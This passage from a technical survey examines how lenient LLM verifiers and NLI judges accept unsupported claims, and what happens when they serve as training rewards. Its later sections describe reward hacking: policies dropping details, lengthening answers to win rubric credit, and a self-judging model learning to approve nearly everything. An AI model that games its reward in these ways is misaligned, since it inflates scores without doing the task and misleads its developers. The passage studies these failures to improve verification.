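Zhu and colleagues adapted their citation reward from *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project that trained a model of the same size for the same kind of task. Both rewards use the same three support scores, F1 formula and 60% weight for F1 within the citation score. But the DR Tulu paper names the three grades without defining them, and leaves the exact prompts to the published code. The "most information" wording appears in DeepRubric and may not have come from DR Tulu.

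DR Tulu's prompt for judging criteria is less strict than DeepRubric's. It asks for a score from 0 to 2 for how "appropriate" the response is given the criterion, with no warning about related topics. How strict the judgment is therefore depends largely on how specific the criterion is. Shao and colleagues contrast "The response should discuss benchmarks" with a criterion that names the benchmarks to mention. They note that a model can score well on vague criteria by mentioning a point superficially, or even by making up facts. When a language model wrote the criteria without search, only 22% were specific. With search, 56% of the initial criteria and 52% of those added during training were specific. A verifier that accepts a superficial mention under a vague criterion has applied the criterion correctly, and the fault lies in how the criterion was written.

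Rewards that average over a list of requirements are loose in another way. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, describe a prompt with three requirements: the response must contain exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". They compare two ways to score a response. Strict success is 1 if the response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, while partial credit is the share of requirements that it meets. They call the difference the relaxation gap:

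relaxation gap = partial credit − strict success

A response that meets two of the three requirements has a gap of 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. The gap exists even when the verifier judges every requirement correctly, so a better verifier can't remove it. Dash and colleagues accept it as a trade-off, because a reward of zero for every imperfect response would often leave the model with nothing to learn from. The same applies to a text scored by the fraction of its atomic facts that the source supports.

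### Rewards that penalise only contradictions

Some rewards differ in how they treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared two of them in experiments on long answers to factual questions. One was VeriScore, which extracts the claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence about each one, and counts how many claims the evidence supports. If S of the N claims are supported, and a good answer in that subject area would contain K correct claims, then

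P = S / N

R = the smaller of S / K and 1

VeriScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is claim precision, which falls with every unsupported claim, whether the evidence contradicts the claim or doesn't settle it. R prevents a model from scoring high by making only one or two safe claims.

The other reward was Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which penalises only contradictions. An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no conflict between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. Three hypothetical answers, each with ten claims and with K set to 10, show the difference between the two rewards.

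| Supported claims | Neither supported nor contradicted | Contradicted claims | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

VeriScore scores the first two answers equally, but Binary RAR gives one of them zero and the other full marks. The third answer also gets full marks, even though none of its claims are supported. This case is extreme, since in practice a search would usually turn up evidence about some of the ten claims. Still, even with a perfect verifier, this reward does not penalize near-miss claims like the one about diastolic pressure.

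This reward design makes sense if the aim is truthful answers. A web search often misses relevant pages, so a claim without supporting evidence may still be true, and penalising it would teach the model to leave out correct but obscure facts. A contradiction is better evidence of an error. The design is less suitable when a reader must be able to check every claim against a source.

The two rewards produced similar results in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. Training with the VeriScore reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 68.0, and training with Binary RAR raised it to 68.1. Qwen3-8B started at 65.6 and scored 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with Binary RAR. The looser reward therefore did no visible harm on VeriScore's measure, which counts unsettled claims against an answer. But the averages combine precision with the number of correct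 claims, so they don't show whether the models trained with Binary RAR made more claims that the evidence couldn't settle.

### Errors that no standard allows

A loose standard can't explain a verdict that violates an explicit strict instruction. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave three small open models strict instructions, yet one accepted claims without enough evidence far more often than the other two. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but all three models judged the same claims under the same instructions, so neither the labels nor the wording can explain the difference. A loose standard also can't explain why a rubric verifier credits related material after being instructed not to.

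The court-decision benchmark leads to a similar conclusion. All seven models had the same brief prompt, but their acceptance rates for not-found claims differed widely. The prompt left room for interpretation, so Llama 3.3 70B may have interpreted "supported" more generously than the others. But the claims included precedents that the court had never cited. Even the definition by Dagan and colleagues would reject those claims, because no typical reader would infer from a decision that the court relied on a case it doesn't mention.

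Contradicted claims are an even clearer case, since no definition of support includes them. All seven models accepted some of them, and the 2019 BERT accepted every HANS pair that swapped subject and object. These errors show that some verifiers fail by any standard, but not how many of the disputed near-miss verdicts are also failures, because a model can accept contradicted claims and incompletely supported ones for different reasons.

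Testing a verifier on the same claims with different instructions would more directly separate the effect of a loose standard from the verifier's errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of a set of near-miss claims when its prompt requires "most information" to be supported, and 15% when the prompt requires every detail to be supported. The looser wording then accounts for 25 percentage points, and the remaining 15 points are errors if people applying the stricter prompt reject those claims.

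Xu's test with conflicting evidence comes close to this design. All four judges gave fewer one-sided verdicts with detailed instructions than with a brief prompt, so much of the apparent error came from the wording of the task. A substantial part remained with the detailed instructions, but the labels are disputed, so it is uncertain how much of that is real error.

Dash and colleagues avoided disputed labels by using requirements that a simple program can check, such as the number of bullet points in a response. In one experiment, a model wrote responses, judged whether they met the requirements, and was trained with its own verdicts as the reward. After 400 training steps, its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to answer "yes" to almost every requirement.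 Ordinary verifiers aren't rewarded for approving everything, so the experiment doesn't show how lenient they are. But a requirement for exactly three bullet points isn't open to interpretation, so the false approvals in this case can't have come from a loose standard.

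## Whether stronger or stricter verifiers remove the error

The three explanations imply different results from better models. If lenient verdicts come from matching words, more careful reading should make them rarer. If they come from gap-filling, greater background knowledge may make them more common. If they come from a loose standard, the instructions should affect them more than the choice of model does. The choice of model clearly has some effect, because the acceptance rate for not-found claims on the court-decision benchmark ranged from under 4% to almost 49% across models. But in several 2026 comparisons that also count wrongly rejected claims, the verifiers that accepted fewer unsupported claims usually also rejected more supported ones.

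### Eight judges on 624 citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM judges on a long report covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. The report resembled those written by deep-research systems, which search the web and attach a source to each claim. The researchers altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, swapping cause and effect or mixing true and false details. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

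Each judge read a claim with the page it cited and decided whether the page supported it. Only 115 of the 624 pairs (18.4%) were supported. F1 scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and all the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest. Overlapping intervals are a weak test of whether judges differ when they all see the same pairs, but these results give little reason to pay for the most expensive one.

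Judges with similar F1 scores can still fail in opposite ways. Leung and colleagues show the false entailment rates only in a chart, but the printed scores are enough to calculate them. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the 115 supported citations, which is 21, and accepted the other 94. If FP is the number of unsupported citations it accepted, then

F1 = 2 × 94 / (2 × 94 + FP + 21) = 0.671

and FP is about 71. There were 509 unsupported citations, so the false entailment rate was 71 / 509, or 14%. The table gives approximate rates for all eight judges, calculated in the same way or from F1 and kappa together.

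| Judge | Relative cost | F1 | Unsupported citations accepted | Supported citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.708 | 11% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 | 5% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 | 2% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 | 2% | 47% |
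| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 | 2% | 45% |

In the Claude and Gemini families, the cheapest model was the most lenient, which is consistent with better models making this error less often. But the more expensive models in both families also rejected far more of the good citations, and GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge of all, was among the strictest.

Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main fault on this task is rejecting good citations, which is true of five judges. But GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each wrongly accepted more than twice as many citations as it wrongly rejected, partly because most of the citations were bad.

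The test has some weaknesses. Six language models proposed the labels before a human reviewer checked them, and two of those models were also among the eight judges. Many of the altered claims contradict their source outright, which makes them easier to reject than a claim with one detail missing. On average, the judges rejected nearly all the negated claims but only about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, which included partial truths and statements credited to the wrong person.

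### Larger models and more roles on fixed evidence

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave every verifier the same evidence so that differences in searching could not affect the result. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, the collection of real-world claims, and mixed the annotators' evidence for each claim with passages written for other claims on related topics. The table shows how many claims of each kind the verifiers labelled correctly.

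| Verifier | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | Not enough evidence (45) | Conflicting (45) | All (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 | 196 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 | 164 |

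The 27B model did worse than the 9B model from the same family because it answered "not enough evidence" much more often, for 151 claims instead of 93. When it did decide, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%), and it did slightly better on claims without enough evidence, but it missed more than half of the supported claims.

In the "Tribunal", two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations appear in the evidence. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side it was proposed for, and the program derives the verdict from the remaining quotations. If none remain, the Tribunal gives no verdict, which the researchers count as "not enough evidence". This happened for 132 of the 300 claims.

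The auditor largely determined how many supporting findings were accepted. When the 9B model proposed quotations, a 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and a stricter 27B auditor accepted 68, but the final verdicts were about equally reliable (78% correct with the 9B auditor and 79% with the 27B auditor).

In another experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still called 11 of the 300 claims supported and 32 refuted, while the 27B judge called 7 supported and 14 refuted. Most of these verdicts matched the correct labels, so the models may have answered from memory or found something relevant in the remaining passages. The 9B Tribunal reached a verdict on 38 claims, only slightly fewer than the single 9B judge's 43. One of the claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The auditor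 accepted as evidence against it a genuine quotation from a passage about an unrelated news story, which mentioned a prank website called React 365.

These results don't show that large models are worse verifiers in general, because the researchers had developed the prompt on the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine and switched off their reasoning output. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, found that size helped. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Going from a 4B to a 30B Qwen3 model raised it from 73.0% to 78.0% on one benchmark, but only from 75.6% to 76.3% on another.

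### What a stricter threshold costs

A higher threshold makes a verifier stricter. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried several thresholds for AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations. On 71 unsupported claims from SciFact, the model caught 37% at a threshold of 0.42, 61% at 0.63 and 90% at 0.83.

The higher thresholds also flagged many more citations in ordinary use. In language models' answers to scientific questions, the 0.42 threshold flagged about 3% to 6% of the citations, depending on the system, while the 0.83 threshold flagged about 46%. Nobody labelled these citations by hand, but the strictest verifier in the study classified only 14–18% of them as unsupported, so most of the citations flagged at 0.83 were probably sound.

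Different verifiers also make this trade-off differently at their standard settings. Goo and colleagues compared five on 208 human-labelled SciFact claims.

| Verifier | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa NLI classifier | 3% | 75% |

AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and the DeBERTa classifier were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, although AttrScore-3B looks far more lenient. The chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scored higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one was 88% for AttrScore-3B, 87% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeBERTa. Most of the difference in the table therefore comes from how high a score each verifier requires to count a claim as supported. The source contradicted all the unsupported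 claims in this test, so the rates may differ for claims with missing evidence.

### Water that boils at 100°C or 212°F

A strict verifier can also reject a claim because the source expresses the same fact differently. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave MiniCheck-7B a document stating that water boils at 212°F. The model rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C, although the two temperatures are the same.

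They also tried ClaimTrace, a model with only 1 billion parameters that they had trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It accepted the claim, but its reasoning wrongly equated 100°C with 100°F before correctly converting 100°C to 212°F. The written steps don't prove that the conversion produced the verdict, because a model that has memorized that water boils at 100°C would also accept the claim. A less familiar temperature would be a better test, such as an oven at 350°F in the source and 177°C in the claim.

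Written reasoning did not solve the problem more generally either. Both models performed close to chance on claims that required arithmetic. On a general benchmark, ClaimTrace's most common error was accepting claims because they shared words with the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. On scientific claims, its most common error was excessive caution. For example, it rejected a correct claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes.

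Letting models reason freely didn't improve accuracy in Ye and colleagues' tests either. The "thinking" versions of their Qwen3 models used roughly 6 to 10 times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their balanced accuracy was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower. The prompt already gave the models specific steps to follow, so free reasoning may help more with a simpler prompt.

### Splitting claims

Ye and colleagues measured how much splitting claims into separate facts helps by removing this step from their system and having the model judge whole claims. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points across two models and two benchmarks. Splitting therefore helped only slightly, which fits Hu and colleagues' earlier finding that models often accepted unsupported facts even when they judged each one separately.

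Splitting can also remove the context that made a claim wrong. Suppose an answer about the invented blood-pressure trial says that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg in each of the 240 participants. A careless split might produce two facts:

- The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg.
- The trial had 240 participants.

The passage supports both parts but not the original claim, because a reduction of 8 mmHg in a trial usually means an average, so splitting would cause a lenient verdict here. Ye and colleagues report only the overall change in accuracy, so their results don't show how often splitting loses context in this way. One possible safeguard is to judge the whole claim as well as its parts and accept it only if the whole and every part pass, though this would also reject more good claims.

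### Requiring the judge to confirm full coverage

Another remedy is to have the judge report how much of the claim the evidence covers. A program then changes "supported" to "not enough evidence" if the reported coverage is too low. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* along with several others, such as requiring the judge to have marked at least one passage as supporting the claim.

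In the main test with small sets of evidence, the coverage rule changed none of the 9B model's verdicts on 293 claims. In a separate test of ten judges, it changed 15 verdicts by Muse Glimmer 30B, which often called a claim supported while reporting incomplete coverage. Together, the rules removed 17 of that model's correct verdicts and corrected only 2 wrong ones. Across all ten judges, they removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones.

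Under a coverage rule, the same judge gives the verdict and reports the coverage, so a judge that fills in a missing detail from memory is likely to report that detail as covered. The rule can catch the error when the judge reports a gap but still accepts the claim, but not when the judge misses the gap.

A related check, which requires a supporting passage, did prevent five false acceptances. In each case, the 9B judge correctly refuted the claim in its reasoning but then entered "supported" as its verdict. One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The check rejected the verdicts because the judge had marked the passages as refuting the claims. It changed them to "not enough evidence" instead of "refuted", which makes no difference to a system that uses only "supported" verdicts.

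The rules offered much less protection with more realistic evidence. With small sets of evidence, the 9B judge was right on 49 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough evidence". For most of those claims, the small sets contained nothing on the subject. When the system searched all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the right subject, and the number of correct verdicts fell to 14. In 48 of the 51 errors, the final verdict was "supported" or "refuted", so it had passed every rule. The annotators may have missed evidence that the larger search found, which would make some of the labels wrong, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

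### Telling the judge to reject missing parts

Developers can also tell a judge to reject a claim when part of it is missing from the source. In their citation test, Leung and colleagues told the judges to reject facts that were "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable". All eight judges still accepted some unsupported citations, from 2% to 14% depending on the judge. The researchers didn't test the judges without this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

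Goo and colleagues compared two prompts for the same verifier, AttrScore-3B, on 802 SciFact claims. Switching from the more lenient prompt to the stricter one cut acceptance of unsupported claims from 52% to 28%, while rejection of supported claims rose only from 6% to 13%. On the smaller set of 208 claims, the same switch cut acceptance of unsupported claims by about 16 points but raised rejection of supported claims by 23.

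Whether a strict instruction causes errors also depends on the labels. In the fixed-evidence study, the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge called this a minor gap and accepted the claim. The 27B judge answered "not enough evidence" because the names were missing.

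The benchmark counts the larger model's answer as wrong, even though that answer follows the prompt more closely and is correct under the strict reading of support. The 27B model gave "not enough evidence" for 59 of the 105 claims labelled supported. If many of those cases resemble this one, some of the model's apparent overcaution comes from the labels and not from poor reading. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't relabel the claims, so we don't know how much.

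Ye and colleagues tested a related restriction by telling their models to use only explicit statements and make no inferences. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Their example shows why some inference is useful. A document says that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa". It doesn't say that vapour can change into ice, but this follows from combining the two reversed steps.

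### Setting the threshold on human labels

If developers have enough claims with human labels, they can choose a threshold that catches a desired share of the unsupported ones. Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal calibration. The verifier scores n unsupported claims, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share of at least 1 − α of future unsupported claims, the threshold is the score at position

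k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 200 unsupported claims and a target of 90%, k is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, which rounds up to 181. The developer uses the 181st-lowest score as the threshold and flags every claim at or below it. The extra 1 in the formula matters for small samples. With 25 labelled claims, a threshold at the 90% point of the scores caught 85% of new unsupported claims on average, while the formula's threshold caught 92%.

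The guarantee applies on average, and only if future unsupported claims resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues showed that it can fail badly otherwise. They set the 0.42 threshold using unrelated passages from the same paper as the true evidence, which are fairly easy to reject. The threshold caught the promised 90% of other easy cases, but only 37% of the harder SciFact claims. Calibrating on hard cases gave the 0.83 threshold and restored the 90% rate, but also produced the very large number of flags described above.

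Human labels therefore let a developer measure the trade-off and choose a point on it, but they don't make the verifier better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. The researchers recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system that will use the verifier. This advice also matters for NLI classifiers, because a good threshold for their entailment scores differs between datasets, as Ye and colleagues note.

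### Voting

Using several judges reduces the error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three judges accepts 15% of near-miss claims, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two accept the same near miss is

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

so the majority accepts about 6%. If all three judges make their mistakes on the same claims, the majority still accepts 15%.

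The fixed-evidence study used a score called error consistency to measure how much judges' errors overlap. The score is 0 when two judges are right or wrong together only as often as chance would predict from their accuracies, and 1 when they are always right and wrong on the same claims. The two Qwen judges of different sizes scored 0.52. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge, which come from different developers, scored 0.78. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

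These scores can give a rough idea of how much voting helps if we assume that the three judges always agree on a share of claims equal to the error consistency and err independently on the rest.

| Error consistency | Near misses accepted by majority | Near misses accepted if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.52 (two sizes of Qwen) | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| 0.78 (Qwen 27B and Gemma) | 13.0% | 11.8% |
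| 1 (identical errors) | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The measured scores cover every kind of error, including excessive caution, so judges may err together on near misses more or less often than they do overall. The shared mistakes on the court-decision benchmark do suggest that errors on near misses are far from independent. Judges can also be too cautious about the same claims. In the ten-judge test by Pavlíček and colleagues, at least seven judges ended with "not enough evidence" on 26 of the 215 supported or refuted claims. If each judge had done so independently at the average rate, there would probably have been fewer than one such claim.

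Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. In the citation test, the two judges that agreed most often were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both among the strictest. Verifiers with different thresholds disagree more. Goo and colleagues compared AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and a DeBERTa classifier on 300 citations and found that one verifier accepted 60–80% of the citations another flagged. But a majority vote among such verifiers partly selects a middle level of strictness, which developers would still have to check against human labels.

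Requiring all the judges to agree reduces false acceptances further, but it can reject many supported claims. If three judges each accept 98% of supported claims, at least 94% will still pass. If each judge rejects 32% of them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the citation test, and the errors are independent, only 31% will pass (0.68³).

Asking the same model several times helps less with near misses than the gain in overall accuracy suggests. Pavlíček and colleagues had the 9B model judge each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single judgment. Almost all the improvement came from refuted claims. On the 45 claims without enough evidence, the majority verdict was right 33 times, the same as the single judgment.

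## What a model learns when trained against a lenient verifier

The acceptance rates reported so far come from verifiers judging fixed sets of claims. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes what it writes to earn more reward, so the verifier increasingly receives the kind of text it has accepted before. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate afterwards.

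### News summaries rewarded for entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, using XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model trained to imitate them learns to add unsupported details.

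The researchers first trained T5, a language model from Google, on these summaries in the ordinary way. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using an NLI classifier that read the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The reward also had a second term, which penalised the policy for drifting away from the model it started as:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log(P_start / P_policy)

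P_start and P_policy are the probabilities that the starting model and the current policy give to the summary. The researchers trained one version with a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and another with a stronger penalty (α = 0.2) and less random word choice. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The human ratings cover 100 articles, and the other figures cover the whole test set.

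| | Before reinforcement learning | Stronger penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the NLI classifier | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Captures the main idea, according to people | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Concise, according to people | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens that also appear in the article | 69% | 72% | 75% |

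Training with the weak penalty did improve consistency, since people found twice as many summaries fully supported afterward. Using the same classifier only to remove unsupported summaries from the ordinary training data was less effective than reinforcement learning. People judged 31% of the resulting summaries supported.

Training also made the summaries less detailed. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training with the stronger penalty, almost always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspicion of manslaughter that explained two arrests. In another 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". This didn't seem to bother readers, who more often judged the shorter summaries to capture the main idea. The policy used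 more of the article's vocabulary but showed little sign of copying long passages. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did worse and cut its summaries to about half the length of the originals. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure.

The classifier remained far more lenient than the human raters. Before reinforcement learning, it accepted 63.9% of summaries while people found 27.3% supported, so at least 36.6% of all summaries were unsupported and still accepted. That gives a minimum false entailment rate:

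before: (63.9 − 27.3) / (100 − 27.3) = 50%

after, with the weak penalty: (94.7 − 56.6) / (100 − 56.6) = 88%

Before training, the classifier could have accepted as many as 88% of the unsupported summaries, but only if it had rejected every supported one. That share almost certainly rose, even though the policy was writing fewer unsupported summaries, because training had removed most of the errors the classifier could detect and nearly all the remaining ones were errors it accepted. The human raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and all three agreed on only 60% of the summaries.

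A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the weak-penalty version. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article gave him no title. He had been an ambassador, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on memorized facts instead of the article. The classifier accepted most of these small additions, so the reward did not discourage the policy from making them.

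### From claims to criteria

The most detailed study of training against a lenient verifier is Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms". An LLM judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

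This task differs from checking a claim against a source, but it requires a similar judgment. The answer serves as the source and the criterion as the claim, so the judge has to decide whether the answer establishes everything the criterion requires. Judges should therefore make the same kinds of mistakes here, and rewarding those mistakes should pose the same basic danger.

The policy's incentives don't carry over as well. With an entailment reward, the verifier checks the claims the policy writes, so each extra detail risks rejection. A rubric judge looks for a fixed list of claims in the policy's text, so the policy has more chances to earn credit if it writes more. This may be why Roit and colleagues' summaries got shorter, while the medical answers in the Scale AI study grew to about four times their original length under the weaker verifier. The rubric also doesn't require support from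 any source, so an answer can earn full credit for a false statement if the criterion asks for it.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, generating 16 answers per prompt. For each subject, they did two runs with the same settings, one with GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers but never supplied the reward.

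### How often the verifiers were wrong before training

To choose the two verifiers, the researchers compared seven candidates with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject. The results for five of the candidates follow, in percent.

| Verifier | "FP", medicine | "FP", science | "FN", medicine | "FN", science | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science |
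|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |

Agreement, FP and FN add up to 100 in each subject, apart from rounding, so FP must be the share of all verdicts that are false positives, although the paper calls it a false-positive rate. The false entailment rate is higher because its denominator includes only the criteria that the answer doesn't meet.

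The panel credited the untrained policy with about 25% of the rubric weight in medicine and 30% in science, leaving about 75% and 70% unmet. Based on these unmet shares, the estimated false entailment rates for GPT-4o-mini are roughly 10.3 / 75 = 14% in medicine and 19.8 / 70 = 28% in science, and those for GPT-OSS-120B are about 6% and 8%. These estimates combine weighted and unweighted results from different prompts. They are probably a little low, because the 25% and 30% count only criteria that all three panel judges credited, and a majority vote would credit more.

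All seven candidates wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly withheld it, partly because untrained answers leave most criteria unmet, which creates more opportunities for false credit.

### The exploitation rate

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of the newly earned reward was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts and compared the verdicts with those from the previous checkpoint. For each criterion, let

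- w be its weight in the rubric,
- N be 1 if the training verifier credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise,
- J be 1 if all three panel judges reject it now, and 0 otherwise.

The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

Suppose four criteria with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 gain credit between two checkpoints, and all three judges on the panel reject the last two. The exploitation rate is (2 + 1) / 8 = 37.5%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count as wrongly credited.

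With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong by the panel's standard rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The stronger verifier therefore made exploitation much rarer, but about a fifth of the new credits were still wrong.

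Larger policies had the same problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The high starting rate in medicine doesn't require any learned exploitation. In the comparison before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and correctly credited about 25 − 6.8 = 18.2%, so about 36% of its credits were already wrong:

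10.3 / (10.3 + 18.2) = 36%

In science, the same calculation gives 44%, well below the 63% measured at the first checkpoint. New credits may be less reliable than credits in general, because a criterion that gains credit after a small change in the answer is often borderline.

### The kinds of mistake that earned reward

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved new credits. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training verifier was wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into six types.

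Treating the invented passage as the policy's whole answer shows how they differ: "In a 12-week trial of 240 adults, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg." The answer meets none of the table's criteria, which are also invented. The paper doesn't give the shares for incomplete enumeration and concept substitution, so the table shows the remainder of each group's total.

| Group | Type | Share | Criterion wrongly credited |
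|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound (36.0%) | Missing conjunct | 32.9% | States that the drug lowered systolic pressure and caused no serious side effects. |
| | Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | Reports three results of the trial. |
| Implicit treated as explicit (34.6%) | Inferred content | 17.9% | States that the participants had high blood pressure. |
| | Missing supporting element | 16.6% | States how far the drug lowered systolic pressure compared with a placebo. |
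| Imprecise verification (29.4%) | Concept substitution | 8.3% | States that the drug lowered diastolic pressure. |
| | Topical alignment | 21.1% | States that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. |

The same near misses cause trouble when verifiers check claims against sources. A verifier that matches words or topics would likely accept topical alignment and concept substitution, and one that fills gaps would likely accept inferred content. But a missing conjunct fits any explanation, because the verifier could have overlooked the second half, filled it in or given it little weight. The types also overlap. The placebo criterion could equally count as a missing conjunct, since it asks for both a reduction and a comparison.

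GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. The mix also barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics, not the weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, though rubrics with many compound criteria could also produce a stable mix. The same two models also described and sorted every case, which could have made the cases look more alike than they were.

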